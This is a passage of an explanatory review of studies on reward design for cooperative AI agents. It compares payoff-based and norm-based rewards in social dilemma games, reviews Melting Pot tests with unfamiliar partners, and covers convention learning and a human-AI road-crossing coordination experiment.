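An agent could also ask what the norms are. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes institutions in which panels of citizens or experts maintain written standards, supply examples and answer agents' questions as they arise. The retailer's agent could ask such a panel whether it may drop a supplier accused of unfair labor practices. This would suit trade and public services better than a café, where questions such as which door to use are too minor for a panel.

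In a small community, it may be enough for the agent to tell somebody what it has inferred. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents represent norms as explicit rules, and the language models write theirs in plain English, so inferred norms can be as easy to inspect as ones written in by designers. Any member of the debating community could have read the newcomer's description and told it that "velmish" was optional.

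## Experiments that run both kinds of reward in the same game

The simulations described so far tested either preferences over payoffs or norm-based rewards, usually against selfish learners. Their results are hard to compare because the games, learning methods and amount of training differed. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with both kinds of reward under the same conditions. Their games are small enough that the payoffs explain most of the results.

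### Six rewards in three games

Two agents play the same game 10,000 times, and each remembers only the last round. For every possible last round, each agent estimates how much reward cooperating and defecting will bring, and it updates these estimates as it plays. The agents act entirely at random at first, then the share of random moves falls steadily to zero at the end. The researchers ran each pairing 100 times.

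The table gives a player's own payoff in the three games:

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperates, other defects | Defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, both players do badly if neither cooperates, but each would rather the other did the cooperating. A selfish player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. In the Stag Hunt, a selfish player does best by making the same choice as the other player.

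The agents had these rewards:

| Agent | Reward in each round | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | Own payoff |
| Total payoff | Both players' payoffs added together | Outcome |
| Equality | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs divided by their total | Outcome |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, 0 for defecting | Conduct |
| Conditional norm | −5 for defecting if the other player cooperated in the last round, otherwise 0 | Conduct |
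| Mixed | Average of the equality and kindness rewards, with kindness scaled down to 1 | Both |

The total-payoff agent has the same preferences as an agent with a social value orientation of 45° and a weighted-sum utility. The kindness agent follows the norm "always cooperate", and the conditional-norm agent follows "do not defect against a cooperator". These rewards replace the agent's own payoff instead of adding to it, so only the selfish and total-payoff agents are rewarded for what they earn.

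### Cooperation and exploitation

The total-payoff, kindness, conditional-norm and mixed agents all learned to cooperate, so the table groups them as "cooperative agents". It shows how often each result occurred in the final round:

| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative agents | Both cooperate: 100% | Both cooperate: 100% | Both cooperate: 100% |
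| Selfish and cooperative | Selfish exploits: 100% | Selfish exploits: 56–57% | Selfish exploits: up to 43% |
| Selfish and equality | Both defect: 100% | Both cooperate: 34% | Both cooperate: 45% |
| Two equality agents | Both defect: 50% | Both defect: 40% | Both defect: 48% |
| Two selfish agents | Both defect: 100% | Both cooperate: 21% | Both defect: 36% |

A total-payoff agent cooperates because cooperating raises the total in all three games, whatever the other player does. A kindness agent gets its bonus every time it cooperates, and a conditional-norm agent never incurs a penalty for cooperating.

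In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents also keep cooperating with a selfish agent that always defects. This is surprising for the conditional norm, which permits defecting against a defector. A player who follows this norm but also values its own payoff would defect to get 2 points instead of 1. The agent here gets a reward of 0 whether it cooperates or defects. It defected in half of the runs against a program that always defects, but in none against a selfish learner. Since the reward favors neither action, the difference presumably comes from details of the learning process.

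The equality agent protects itself better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its reward is 1 if both players do the same thing and 0.4 if only one defects, so it learns to defect against a defector. But mutual defection earns it the same reward as mutual cooperation, and two equality agents ended up defecting in half of the runs. The same happened when an equality agent played against Tit for Tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move.

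Equality agents also defected against cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, although their reward gives them no incentive to do so. An appendix to *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas* attributes this to unfinished learning, because equality agents cooperated with these partners in every run when training lasted 50,000 rounds.

The payoffs may explain why equality agents learn slowly. While its partner acts at random, an equality agent averages 0.7 whether it cooperates or defects, so it has nothing to learn until the partner becomes predictable. The same is true of a selfish agent in the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, where both actions average 3 points against a random partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting averages 3 and cooperating only 2, so a selfish agent learns to defect from the start.

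This would explain an odd result in the Stag Hunt, where selfish agents defected against cooperative partners in up to 43% of runs, although this earned them 4 points instead of 5. They did not make this mistake with a program that cooperated from the first round. Some of the apparent exploitation in the table is therefore agents failing to learn which action earns them more.

### Which rewards were easier to learn

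In another test, agents acted at random only 5% of the time throughout, and each played the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own type. Kindness and conditional-norm agents still learned to cooperate. Pairs of total-payoff agents and pairs of equality agents reached each of the four possible outcomes in about a quarter of the runs, and which outcome they reached depended on what happened early in the run.

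This favors the norm-based rewards, but part of the advantage may come from the learning setup. All the agents' estimates started at 0. Every outcome gives a total-payoff or equality agent a positive reward, so whichever action it tries first looks better than the untried one. A kindness agent gets nothing for defecting and a conditional-norm agent can lose 5, so neither is as likely to get stuck on defection. Higher starting estimates would probably have helped the outcome-based agents.

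The mixed agent was meant to combine kindness with the equality agent's self-protection, but selfish agents exploited it as easily as they did the kindness agent. Against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gets a reward of 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting. The payoffs imply that defecting becomes better once equality has more than 62.5% of the weight, but in the experiments the agent defended itself only above 80%, where it behaved like a pure equality agent.

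All pairings of cooperative agents did equally well on total payoff, equality and the payoff of the worse-off player. The agents rewarded for equality produced less equality than the cooperative agents because they had not finished learning. The largest difference in this study is therefore between the equality reward and the other moral rewards, not between rewards for outcomes and rewards for following norms. An agent rewarded for the total payoff behaves like one rewarded for following a cooperative norm when cooperating always raises the total.

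### When agents choose their partners

These two types began to differ once agents could choose whom to play with. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, put 16 agents in each population. In every episode, each agent saw every other agent's last move, chose a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0.

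The populations included selfish agents, the four basic moral types (without the mixed agent) and an antisocial opposite of each moral type. One antisocial agent tries to lower the total payoff, and another gets a bonus for every defection. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. The researchers ran each population 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

Cooperation reached about 70% when most agents were total-payoff or kindness agents, settled at about 60% when most followed the conditional norm, and was lower still when most were equality agents.

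The conditional-norm agents themselves learned early in training to cooperate almost all the time. Cooperation in their population was lower because they preferred to play with antisocial agents, which defected against them. An agent cannot break the norm "do not defect against a cooperator" if its partner is a defector. All agents made random moves 5% of the time, so a norm follower that chose a cooperative partner would sometimes defect by accident. With a penalty of 5, these accidents would reduce its reward by at most 0.25 per game on average. To avoid this loss, it gave up the 3 points it could have earned with a cooperator and usually got 0.

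Tennant and colleagues call this behavior self-sabotaging. The norm followers earned high rewards by their own standard but generally had the lowest game payoffs of any type. They also made defection advantageous, since agents rewarded for lowering the total payoff and agents given a bonus for defecting earned especially high payoffs in this population.

A total-payoff agent has a reason to avoid defectors, because if it cooperates, the total is 6 with a cooperative partner and 4 with a defector. Kindness agents get the same bonus with any partner, so they have no reason to seek out defectors. The conditional norm caused trouble because it restricted how agents treated cooperators but gave them no reason to want cooperative partners.

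Unexpectedly, the selfish agent cooperated about 40% of the time when equality agents were the majority. In nearly every other population, it learned to defect most of the time. Even among total-payoff agents, its cooperation fell to 10% in the second half of training. A selfish agent always gains by defecting against a partner that cooperates no matter what, but it probably gains less by defecting against one that tries to match its behavior.

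However, the equality agents in this population cooperated only about 40% of the time. Their average equality score stayed at or below 0.7, compared with 0.5 for random play, and about half of that equality came from mutual defection. They made a selfish agent more cooperative than a population of reliable cooperators did, but the group as a whole cooperated less.

### Training a language model on the rewards

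*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied some of these rewards to Gemma2-2b, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. The study did not test an equality reward, so it compares a total-payoff reward with the conditional norm.

The model received a written table of payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma and a description of the last round. The text did not name the game and called the two actions "action1" and "action2". The model answered with one of them, and reinforcement learning adjusted it over 1,000 episodes to raise its reward. The penalty for breaking the norm was 3, and any answer other than the two actions cost 6. The table summarizes what the model learned against Tit for Tat, averaged over five training runs:

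| Reward | Learned behavior |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defects |
| Total payoff | Cooperates |
| Conditional norm | Almost never defects against a cooperator, and usually cooperates |
| Own payoff and conditional norm | Avoids defecting against a cooperator, but cooperates and defects equally often overall |

The selfish model did poorly even at earning points for itself. Against Tit for Tat, constant defection earns 1 point a round after the first, while constant cooperation earns 3. The model seems to have learned from each round's payoff without accounting for how its move would affect the next round.

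The combined reward is the closest to the norm-compliance rewards discussed earlier. Defecting gains the model 1 point in any round, but it also brings a 3-point penalty after the other player has cooperated. The model therefore has a reason to cooperate only with cooperators.

Results were similar when two copies of the model learned together, although the total-payoff and combined rewards then led to slightly more defection.

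Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a model could unlearn selfishness. They rewarded it for its own payoff for 500 episodes, then for the total payoff or for following the conditional norm for another 500. The model became more cooperative with either moral reward, but by the end of training it cooperated less than models that had received that reward from the start. In later tests it played much like those models, though it fell further short of the moral standards. The retrained model had only half as many episodes with the moral reward, so the gap does not show that selfish habits are hard to remove.

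### Carrying a reward over to other games

The researchers then tested the trained models on four other games with different payoffs, using new labels for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. They measured how far each model fell short of the best possible score on the norm and on the total payoff.

The norm carried over better. The model trained on it almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games, and it mostly defected after the opponent had defected. The model trained on the total payoff cooperated whatever the opponent had done and whatever the payoffs were. In most of the games it still achieved the highest total payoff of all the models, but it did badly in a game where defecting is better for everyone:

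| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

An agent aiming to maximize the total payoff would try to get both players to defect here. This model had instead learned to choose the cooperative action, which was always the right choice for the reward in the game it trained on, and that habit failed when the payoffs changed.

The conditional norm refers only to the names of the actions, so a model can follow it in any game without using the payoffs. This makes the norm's success in carrying over to other games less impressive. The total-payoff model, which always cooperated, met the norm just as well as the model trained on it. In the game above, following the norm after the opponent has cooperated can even prevent the players from reaching the outcome that gives them 4 points each, so they would have no reason to want the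 norm there.

The models' choices also depended on how the researchers presented the game. When they swapped the meanings of the original labels, the selfish model appeared very moral and the moral models appeared less moral, because each kept choosing its usual label. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. When the researchers replaced the table with a description of flatmates deciding whether to clean the house, the models chose more randomly but still leaned toward what they had been trained to do.

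These experiments used a very small model. Singh (2026) found in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* that training with moral rewards made larger models more robust, though not completely. The effect was clearest in a model with 27 billion parameters, but the training also lowered that model's accuracy on a test of ethical judgment by about 11 percentage points.

### How fair the comparison is

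The norm-based agents in all three studies by Tennant and colleagues follow rules that the researchers chose. Nobody in the group has to approve of these rules, expect others to follow them or punish violations. The agents cooperate because the researchers picked cooperative rules. The 2024 study illustrates this with an antisocial agent that gets a reward of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, the reverse of the conditional norm's reward. The results show what an agent does once it has a particular norm, but not whether a group would arrive at that norm or what an agent would do if the group abandoned it.

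Leaving out the agent's own payoff also affects the comparison. The equality agent has no preference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while the inequity-averse agents that Hughes and colleagues trained kept their own reward and would prefer mutual cooperation. Adding the payoff back could improve or worsen the results for outcome-based preferences. An inequity-averse agent with an α and β of 0.5 cooperates only if it is at least 83% sure that the other will, so it would probably learn to defect while its partner was still acting at random. With an α of 0 and a β of 1, the setting that worked best for the agents Mohamed and colleagues trained in Escape Room, it needs to be only 33% sure and would start by cooperating.

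The missing payoff more clearly handicaps the conditional norm. If the norm followers in the 2024 study had also valued what they earned, a cooperative partner would have been worth about 2.75 points to them, after allowing for accidental violations, and a defector at most about 1. They would then have had a strong reason to choose cooperators, so their self-sabotage probably results from this design rather than from norm-following in general.

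Tennant and colleagues reported in 2024 that smaller bonuses and penalties did not change the overall results. This robustness check is less informative than it would otherwise be, because the size of a penalty matters mainly when an agent could gain something by incurring it, and these agents had nothing to gain.

The small games also favor norm-based rewards because each has an action labeled "cooperate", which let the researchers define a violation in one line. In Cleanup, no single action counts as cooperating, so a designer would have to decide how much cleaning is enough before penalizing anyone for defecting against a cooperator. Rewards based on total payoff or equality don't need such a definition, but they require the agent to know what the others earn.

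No published study appears to have directly compared the two kinds of reward in a richer environment. In sequential social dilemmas, Mohamed and colleagues tested only outcome-based social rewards, as did Demir and colleagues, while Vinitsky and colleagues tested only a norm-based one.

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) comes closer, with two games in which agents gather berries and can throw them to one another. It gives agents that learn norms a concern for the worst-off, based on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. But it compares these agents with ordinary learners, so it cannot separate the effects of following norms and caring about outcomes.

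*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, on examples of either self-interested or moral choices. The moral choices came from a formula that gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The formula takes no account of how payoffs are shared or what the agent's group approves of. The training examples came from another small game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players move in turn.

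## Tests with unfamiliar partners

In most of the simulations described so far, agents met only co-players that had learned alongside them, but a designer rarely controls everyone an agent will deal with. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. Whether its cars are a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, they have to cope with human drivers and competitors' cars.

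Agents that cooperate with one another can fail with strangers in two ways. The strangers may defect and exploit them, and agents that have only met cooperators have had no chance to learn how to respond. Or the strangers may be willing to cooperate but follow a different convention, such as driving on the left. Nobody gains when an agent follows the wrong convention, and the agent can't correct the mistake by being more generous.

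### How Melting Pot works

Melting Pot is a set of tests from the AI company DeepMind. Researchers can train a group of agents in a game for as long as they like. They then stop the training and place some of these agents in the same game with co-players the agents have never met. The score is the average return of the tested agents only.

The designers trained most of the unfamiliar co-players with special rewards, such as a reward for collecting only one kind of resource. They built others by combining trained behaviors with simple rules. For example, one co-player in Clean Up cleans only while others are cleaning. In some scenarios, a few unfamiliar co-players join a group made up mostly of the agents being tested. In others, a few tested agents visit an established group, which can test whether they follow its conventions. Another test fills every place with copies of a single agent to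 find out what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents in 21 games and tested them in about 85 scenarios. They used each of three learning algorithms to train both selfish agents and agents that all received the group's average reward. In a two-player game, the average reward is equivalent to a social value orientation (SVO) of 45°.

The table gives the average return per tested agent for V-MPO, the algorithm that did best overall. In the last three games, eight players collect resources that stand for different moves, and the resources they are carrying determine their payoffs when they interact.

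| Game | Co-players | Selfish agents | Group-payoff agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Own group | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Clean Up | 3 free-riders among 7 players | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Commons Harvest | Own group | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Commons Harvest | 2 over-harvesters among 16 players | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Commons Harvest | 6 over-harvesters among 16 players | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Own group | 7.3 | 18.6 |
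| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 defectors among 8 players | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 7 cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| Stag Hunt | Own group | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| Stag Hunt | 7 players that hunt hares | 20.8 | 3.7 |
| Pure Coordination | Own group | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Pure Coordination | 7 players that always choose one color | 1.4 | 0.9 |

### Group-payoff agents among strangers

Exploitation is easiest to see in Commons Harvest. Two over-harvesters eliminated most of what the group-payoff agents gained by restraint, and with six, the group-payoff agents did worse than selfish agents. According to Leibo and colleagues, the solution is to harvest sustainably and use the beam to keep over-harvesters away from the apples. Agents trained only with restrained co-players have little reason to learn this.

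Group-payoff agents also lost most of their return in Clean Up when they played with free-riders, but they still did better than selfish agents, which earned nothing even in their own group. Part of the loss may have come from leaving out members that did the cleaning, which would lower the return even if the strangers were not free-riders. When copies of a single group-payoff agent filled the game, they averaged only 13.5, so the original group probably relied on particular members to clean.

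The result with seven cooperators is harder to explain. Nobody was there to exploit the visitor, yet it earned a third of what group-payoff agents earned in their own group. A possible reason is that an agent rewarded from a common pool gets a share of whatever the others earn, so it has little need to seek out interactions itself. That habit lowers its return when only its own earnings count.

The selfish visitor earned 21.3 from the same cooperators, mostly by defecting against them. Leibo and colleagues describe this as the rational objective in this scenario. The main score therefore favors exploiting cooperators, and an agent that followed the norm "do not defect against a cooperator" would score lower. On a separate measure, co-players earned more on average with group-payoff agents than with selfish ones.

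In the two-player Stag Hunt, a hare hunter gets 2 points whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing when a visitor hunts the stag alone. The visitor has failed to follow the local convention, but Leibo and colleagues attribute the poor results in the Stag Hunt to exploitation by defectors. With OPRE, another of the algorithms, group-payoff agents earned 41.6 in their own group and 2.4 among hare hunters, while selfish agents earned 29.5 and 26.4.

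Pure Coordination tests conventions more directly. Players earn points only by choosing the same color out of three, and no color is better than another. Both kinds of agent did badly when they visited a group that had settled on one color, averaging 1.4 and 0.9, while agents trained with each of these groups averaged 3.4. As in the driving game, caring about the others' payoffs does not help an agent choose a color.

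In Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game, selfish agents averaged 125.5 and group-payoff agents 32.8 when four agents that preferred red joined twelve that planted green. The selfish agents seemed to adapt much better, but a visitor can earn a lot by eating green berries without planting anything, so a high score doesn't show that the agents recognized the group's convention.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the tests to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. Group-payoff agents again did worse than selfish ones overall, but they did best in Clean Up, two versions of Commons Harvest, and the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt games. The Stag Hunt result is the opposite of the 2021 one. It is unclear how far either result depends on the reward, because the scenarios and the learning algorithms had both changed and the 2022 study averaged only three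 training runs. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that, to do well in every game, an agent would have to balance self-interest and concern for others according to the circumstances.

### High scores without cooperation

The result of a later contest is another reason to be cautious about these scores. Twenty-three teams entered agents, and the organizers tested the final entries in 51 held-out scenarios, usually for 80 episodes each. The winning entry used hand-written rules for each game instead of a learned policy.

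In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to estimate what each entry was good at. The organizers had labeled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. If an entry does much worse in scenarios that require reciprocity, the model assigns it a low probability of having that ability. The model also estimates how well each entry does when a scenario requires none of these abilities.

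The highest-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios that required no cooperative ability. Some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better at following conventions and reciprocating. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage from scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

The estimates for particular abilities are less certain. Some abilities appeared in only a few scenarios, and Tešić and colleagues kept only seven of the original sixteen labels, partly because the others were not associated with lower scores. The model predicted the scores poorly for several entries. Even so, a high average on Melting Pot is weak evidence that an agent cooperates well with strangers.

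### Training partners with different preferences

An agent may cope better with strangers if its training partners behave differently from one another. Designers can vary the partners' behavior by varying their preferences, as McKee and colleagues did in 2020 with mixed SVO populations. In 2022, McKee, Leibo and colleagues measured this diversity by comparing how often agents choose each action in the same situation. Both studies found that mixing SVOs made behavior more varied in games with incentives like those of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

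*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* tested whether this variety helps an agent deal with strangers. The researchers trained four agents with SVOs of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° and then stopped their learning. (An agent with a negative angle gains when the other loses.) A new, selfish agent learned by playing with them. For comparison, another selfish agent learned with four selfish partners.

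The researchers did this for two-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, which has the same structure as the Volunteer's Dilemma. They tested the new agents on Melting Pot's held-out partners, which included constant cooperators, constant defectors, Tit for Tat players and players that permanently stop cooperating after one or two defections. They also used a five-player game in which some mushrooms reward the agent that eats them and others reward everyone or only the other players. A score of 1 means that an agent did best in every scenario, and 0 means that it did worst:

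| Game | Trained with varied SVOs | Trained with selfish partners | Original selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Varied partners slightly improved the score in the Stag Hunt, made almost no difference in the mushroom game, and lowered the score in the other two games. In the mushroom game, including earlier, less skilled versions of each partner in training helped more. With those versions included, the agent scored higher with selfish partners (0.846) than with varied ones (0.764).

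The agents' behavior changed more than their scores. In the Stag Hunt, selfish partners always played safe, so an agent trained with them did too. An agent trained with varied partners met both kinds of player and learned to hunt with those that hunted and play safe with those that didn't. In Chicken, it learned to do the opposite of its partner. This didn't raise its score, probably because many of the held-out partners mostly defected and all the trained agents responded to constant defectors in similar ways.

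In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new agent defected against everyone. Each of its training partners either cooperated or defected regardless of what the agent did, so defecting always earned the most reward. Against a Tit for Tat player, constant defection earns less than cooperation, because Tit for Tat keeps cooperating with a cooperator. Varying how much the training partners cared about others did not produce any that reciprocated, and an agent needs such partners to learn that cooperating can earn more.

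The agent that faced strangers was selfish, and the study used SVO only to create varied partners for it. The study therefore did not test whether an agent that has an SVO itself copes better with strangers.

### Learning a convention from a few observations

Varied partners can prepare an agent for several kinds of stranger, but they can't tell it which convention a particular group uses. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, give the agent a few observations of the group it will join. The agent still trains in simulation with other learning agents, but it now tries to maximize

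expected reward + λ · Σ log π(a | s)

Here, s is a situation in which the researchers observed a group member, a is what that member did, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would do the same. The weight λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how much the observations matter. If a group member kept right and the agent would do so only 10% of the time, that observation contributes −2.3 to the sum. At 90%, it contributes −0.1, so training pushes the agent toward keeping right.

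In the first experiment, ten agents drove around a grid to reach their goals, gaining 1 point for each goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. An agent did much worse when it joined a group with the other convention. When the agent also trained in simulation, 20 observations, two for each member of the new group, were enough for it to learn that group's convention. An agent that only copied the observations did not learn to drive well.

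In the second experiment, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the target and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, which had to go to that landmark. Even with one distinct symbol per landmark, there were 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages, and a speaker and listener that had trained separately could not communicate. Speakers could learn a group's language by copying alone, since they had only three symbols to learn. Listeners also had to learn how to move, so they needed both the observations and the simulated training.

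The third experiment used a Stag Hunt on a grid, where a plant gives 1 point and a stag gives 5 to each player if they reach it together. Agents trained in the usual way never learned to hunt the stag. An agent that was also given a moderate number of observations of players hunting often learned to join them. Peysakhovich and Lerer had earlier encouraged hunting by making an agent care about its partner's payoff. Here the agent's preferences stayed the same, and it learned to hunt because the observations gave it information about what its partner would do.

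Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove that observations help in a simple model where two players take turns choosing their best response to each other. The proof covers games in which one player moving closer to a convention gives the other a reason to do the same. If the players would have reached the group's convention anyway, starting from the observed actions never prevents them from reaching it. Some observations also let them reach it from starting points that would otherwise have led elsewhere.

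The method relies on the group already being at an equilibrium, where a newcomer does best by following the group's convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave social dilemmas to future work. In such dilemmas, observations of the group could even make a newcomer less cooperative, because a selfish agent that sees others reliably cleaning the river learns that it can eat apples without helping.

### Crossing the road with people

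The partners in these experiments were all artificial agents. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied coordination with people in a game where a pedestrian and a driver approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. Whoever crosses first gets 50 more. If they collide, both lose their points, and the pedestrian loses another 150 and the driver another 100.

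The researchers first had 96 people play 3,456 games with one another, and compared the games in which the two players' combined score was high with the others. They identified three principles behind the better games:

- The outcome should become clear early. The researchers measured uncertainty with a network that predicted who would cross first or whether the players would collide.
- One player should press ahead while the other gives way. The researchers turned each player's speed and progress into an SVO angle and checked whether the two angles added up to about 90°.
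- The player with the advantage should usually go first, for example because it is closer or faster.

The SVO angle here describes what a player is currently doing, not what the player wants. Two players at 45° would also add up to 90°, but this wouldn't settle who goes first, so the third principle breaks the tie. When identical agents played each other, those without this principle scored lower. The principle works like the rule that whoever arrived first keeps the territory, though it also favors the driver, who has less to lose in a collision.

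Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into the instructions for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play in real time, so they trained a small network to imitate its decisions. Another 24 people then each played 72 games, 18 with each of four versions of the agent. The participants did not know that all their opponents were artificial.

| Compared with | Norm-guided agent's own score | Combined score of agent and person |
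|---|---|---|
| Agent given only the rules of the game | About 2.5 times as high | Nearly 4 times as high |
| Agent told to predict the other's intentions first | 9% higher | 51% higher |
| Agent told to put safety first | 11% higher | 12% higher |
| People playing each other in the first experiment | 24% higher | 43% higher |

The people also earned more with the norm-guided agent than with any other version, averaging 68 points, so its advantage did not come at their expense. But simply telling the agent to put safety first achieved most of the large improvement over the basic agent, so the norms added less than that improvement suggests.

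In games between artificial agents, networks trained to imitate human decisions scored lower than the norm-guided agent. The network trained only on the best human games did worse than those trained on a wider range, perhaps because its training data didn't show how to recover from a bad start. Copying examples was not enough for Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents either.

The study uses "norm" broadly. The researchers chose the principles because they were associated with high scores, not because people approved of them. The instructions also include advice that would help a selfish player, such as accelerating when it has a clear advantage, so some of the improvement may come from better strategy.

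A further experiment built the principles into a reinforcement learning agent's reward, which is closer to rewarding norm compliance. The agent lost reward when the outcome stayed uncertain or the two SVO angles did not add up to 90°, but it also gained reward when the players' expected total payoff rose. By the end of training, its estimated collision probability was about 5%, compared with 15% for an agent that maximized only its own score. The researchers had also doubled the norm-guided agent's weight on avoiding collisions, so the norm terms alone do not explain the difference. The norm-guided agent played only against artificial opponents of the same kinds it had met in training.

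### Exposure to the two failures

The agents most clearly exposed to exploitation are those rewarded for the group's payoff, strongly altruistic agents, the guilty agents in Cleanup, and those that follow the norm "always cooperate". A norm that allows defecting against defectors protects an agent better, as long as the agent also values its own payoff.

An agent can't learn from either type of reward which convention a new group uses. A preference over payoffs lets the agent switch once it finds out, but a penalty for breaking an old norm can prevent the switch. In the driving game, where matching the other driver is worth 1 point, an agent with a penalty of 2 for driving on the left keeps right even when it knows that everyone else keeps left. Norm-based rewards help an agent in a new group only if it updates its idea of the norm. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents have frozen classifiers,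 so in a new group they would still get a bonus for enforcing the old group's rules.

The tests do not cover both failures for both kinds of reward. The two Melting Pot studies compared selfish agents with group-payoff agents but included no agents that were inequity-averse or rewarded for following norms. The tests of norm learning did little to measure exploitation. NormGym's newcomers faced unfamiliar norms, but the main measure was whether they complied. At the crossing, each person played only 18 games with the norm-guided agent, mixed in with games against three others, so people had little chance to learn when it would give way and exploit that.

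## Tests in which the group's expectations change

An agent can face unfamiliar expectations in a group it already knows if the other members start to behave differently or approve of different things, or if the payoffs change. These changes often happen together. When COVID-19 spread, handshakes became riskier, people began to consider them inappropriate, and many stopped offering them. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* cites handshaking as a norm that shifted after a sudden change in the environment, but adds that norms often change without such a trigger.

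### An expected contribution that falls from 10 to 5

In the earlier public goods game, four players have 20 tokens each, and every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each of them. The group expects everyone to give 10 tokens, and when they all do, each player ends up with 26. If the group then comes to think that 5 tokens are enough and everyone gives 5, each player ends up with 23.

An inequity-averse agent whose α and β are both 0.7 does best to match the other three while they still give 10. Giving one token less would gain it 0.6 tokens, but it would lose 0.7 points for being a token ahead. It keeps giving 10 even if the others have all announced that 5 is enough. When they do drop to 5, it ends up with 20 tokens to their 25, and from then on it does best to give 5 as well.

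A norm-following agent might instead lose 1 point of utility for every token it gives below its estimate of the norm. It gains only 0.6 by keeping a token, so it gives 10 as long as its estimate is 10. When the estimate falls to 5, it gives 5, even if the others haven't started giving less. If its estimate is frozen, like the classifier that Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training, it keeps giving 10 after the others drop to 5 and finishes every round from then on 5 tokens behind them.

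The agent's behavior also depends on whether it estimates the norm from what the others approve or from what they do. The table shows what each agent gives after one thing has changed and everything else has stayed the same:

| Agent | Others approve of 5 but still give 10 | Others give 5 but still approve of 10 | Each token returns 0.2 instead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity-averse | 10 | 5 | 0 |
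| Norm estimated from approval | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Norm estimated from conduct | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Norm estimate frozen at 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The change in payoffs distinguishes an inequity-averse agent from one that estimates the norm from conduct, which the first two changes cannot do. At a return of 0.2, contributing is wasteful because each contributed token is worth only 0.8 tokens to the whole group. The inequity-averse agent stops contributing, because keeping a token now adds 0.8 to its utility and subtracts 0.7. The norm-following agents keep contributing until the group changes its norm. An agent with a social value orientation of 60° and a weighted-sum utility responds only to the change in payoffs. It gives all 20 tokens at the higher return and none at the lower one, whatever the others do or think.

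Inequity aversion also makes contributions easier to lower than to raise. An inequity-averse agent in this game does best to match the lowest contributor, so it drops to 5 as soon as one of the other three does. If everyone is giving 5 and two of the others return to 10, the agent does best to stay at 5 until the third returns too. An agent that estimates the norm from approval would treat a single low contributor as a violator, as long as the others still disapproved of giving 5.

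### How quickly an estimate can change

An agent that keeps learning can still be slow to notice a change. In the earlier example of Bayesian norm learning, each apple that someone left alone multiplied the odds of a norm against taking it by 4.5, and each apple taken divided them by 8. A learner that has seen four apples left alone needs to see only two taken before it thinks the norm probably doesn't exist, but one that has seen 20 left alone needs to see 14 taken. The members who have been in a group longest would therefore be the last to notice that a norm had lapsed.

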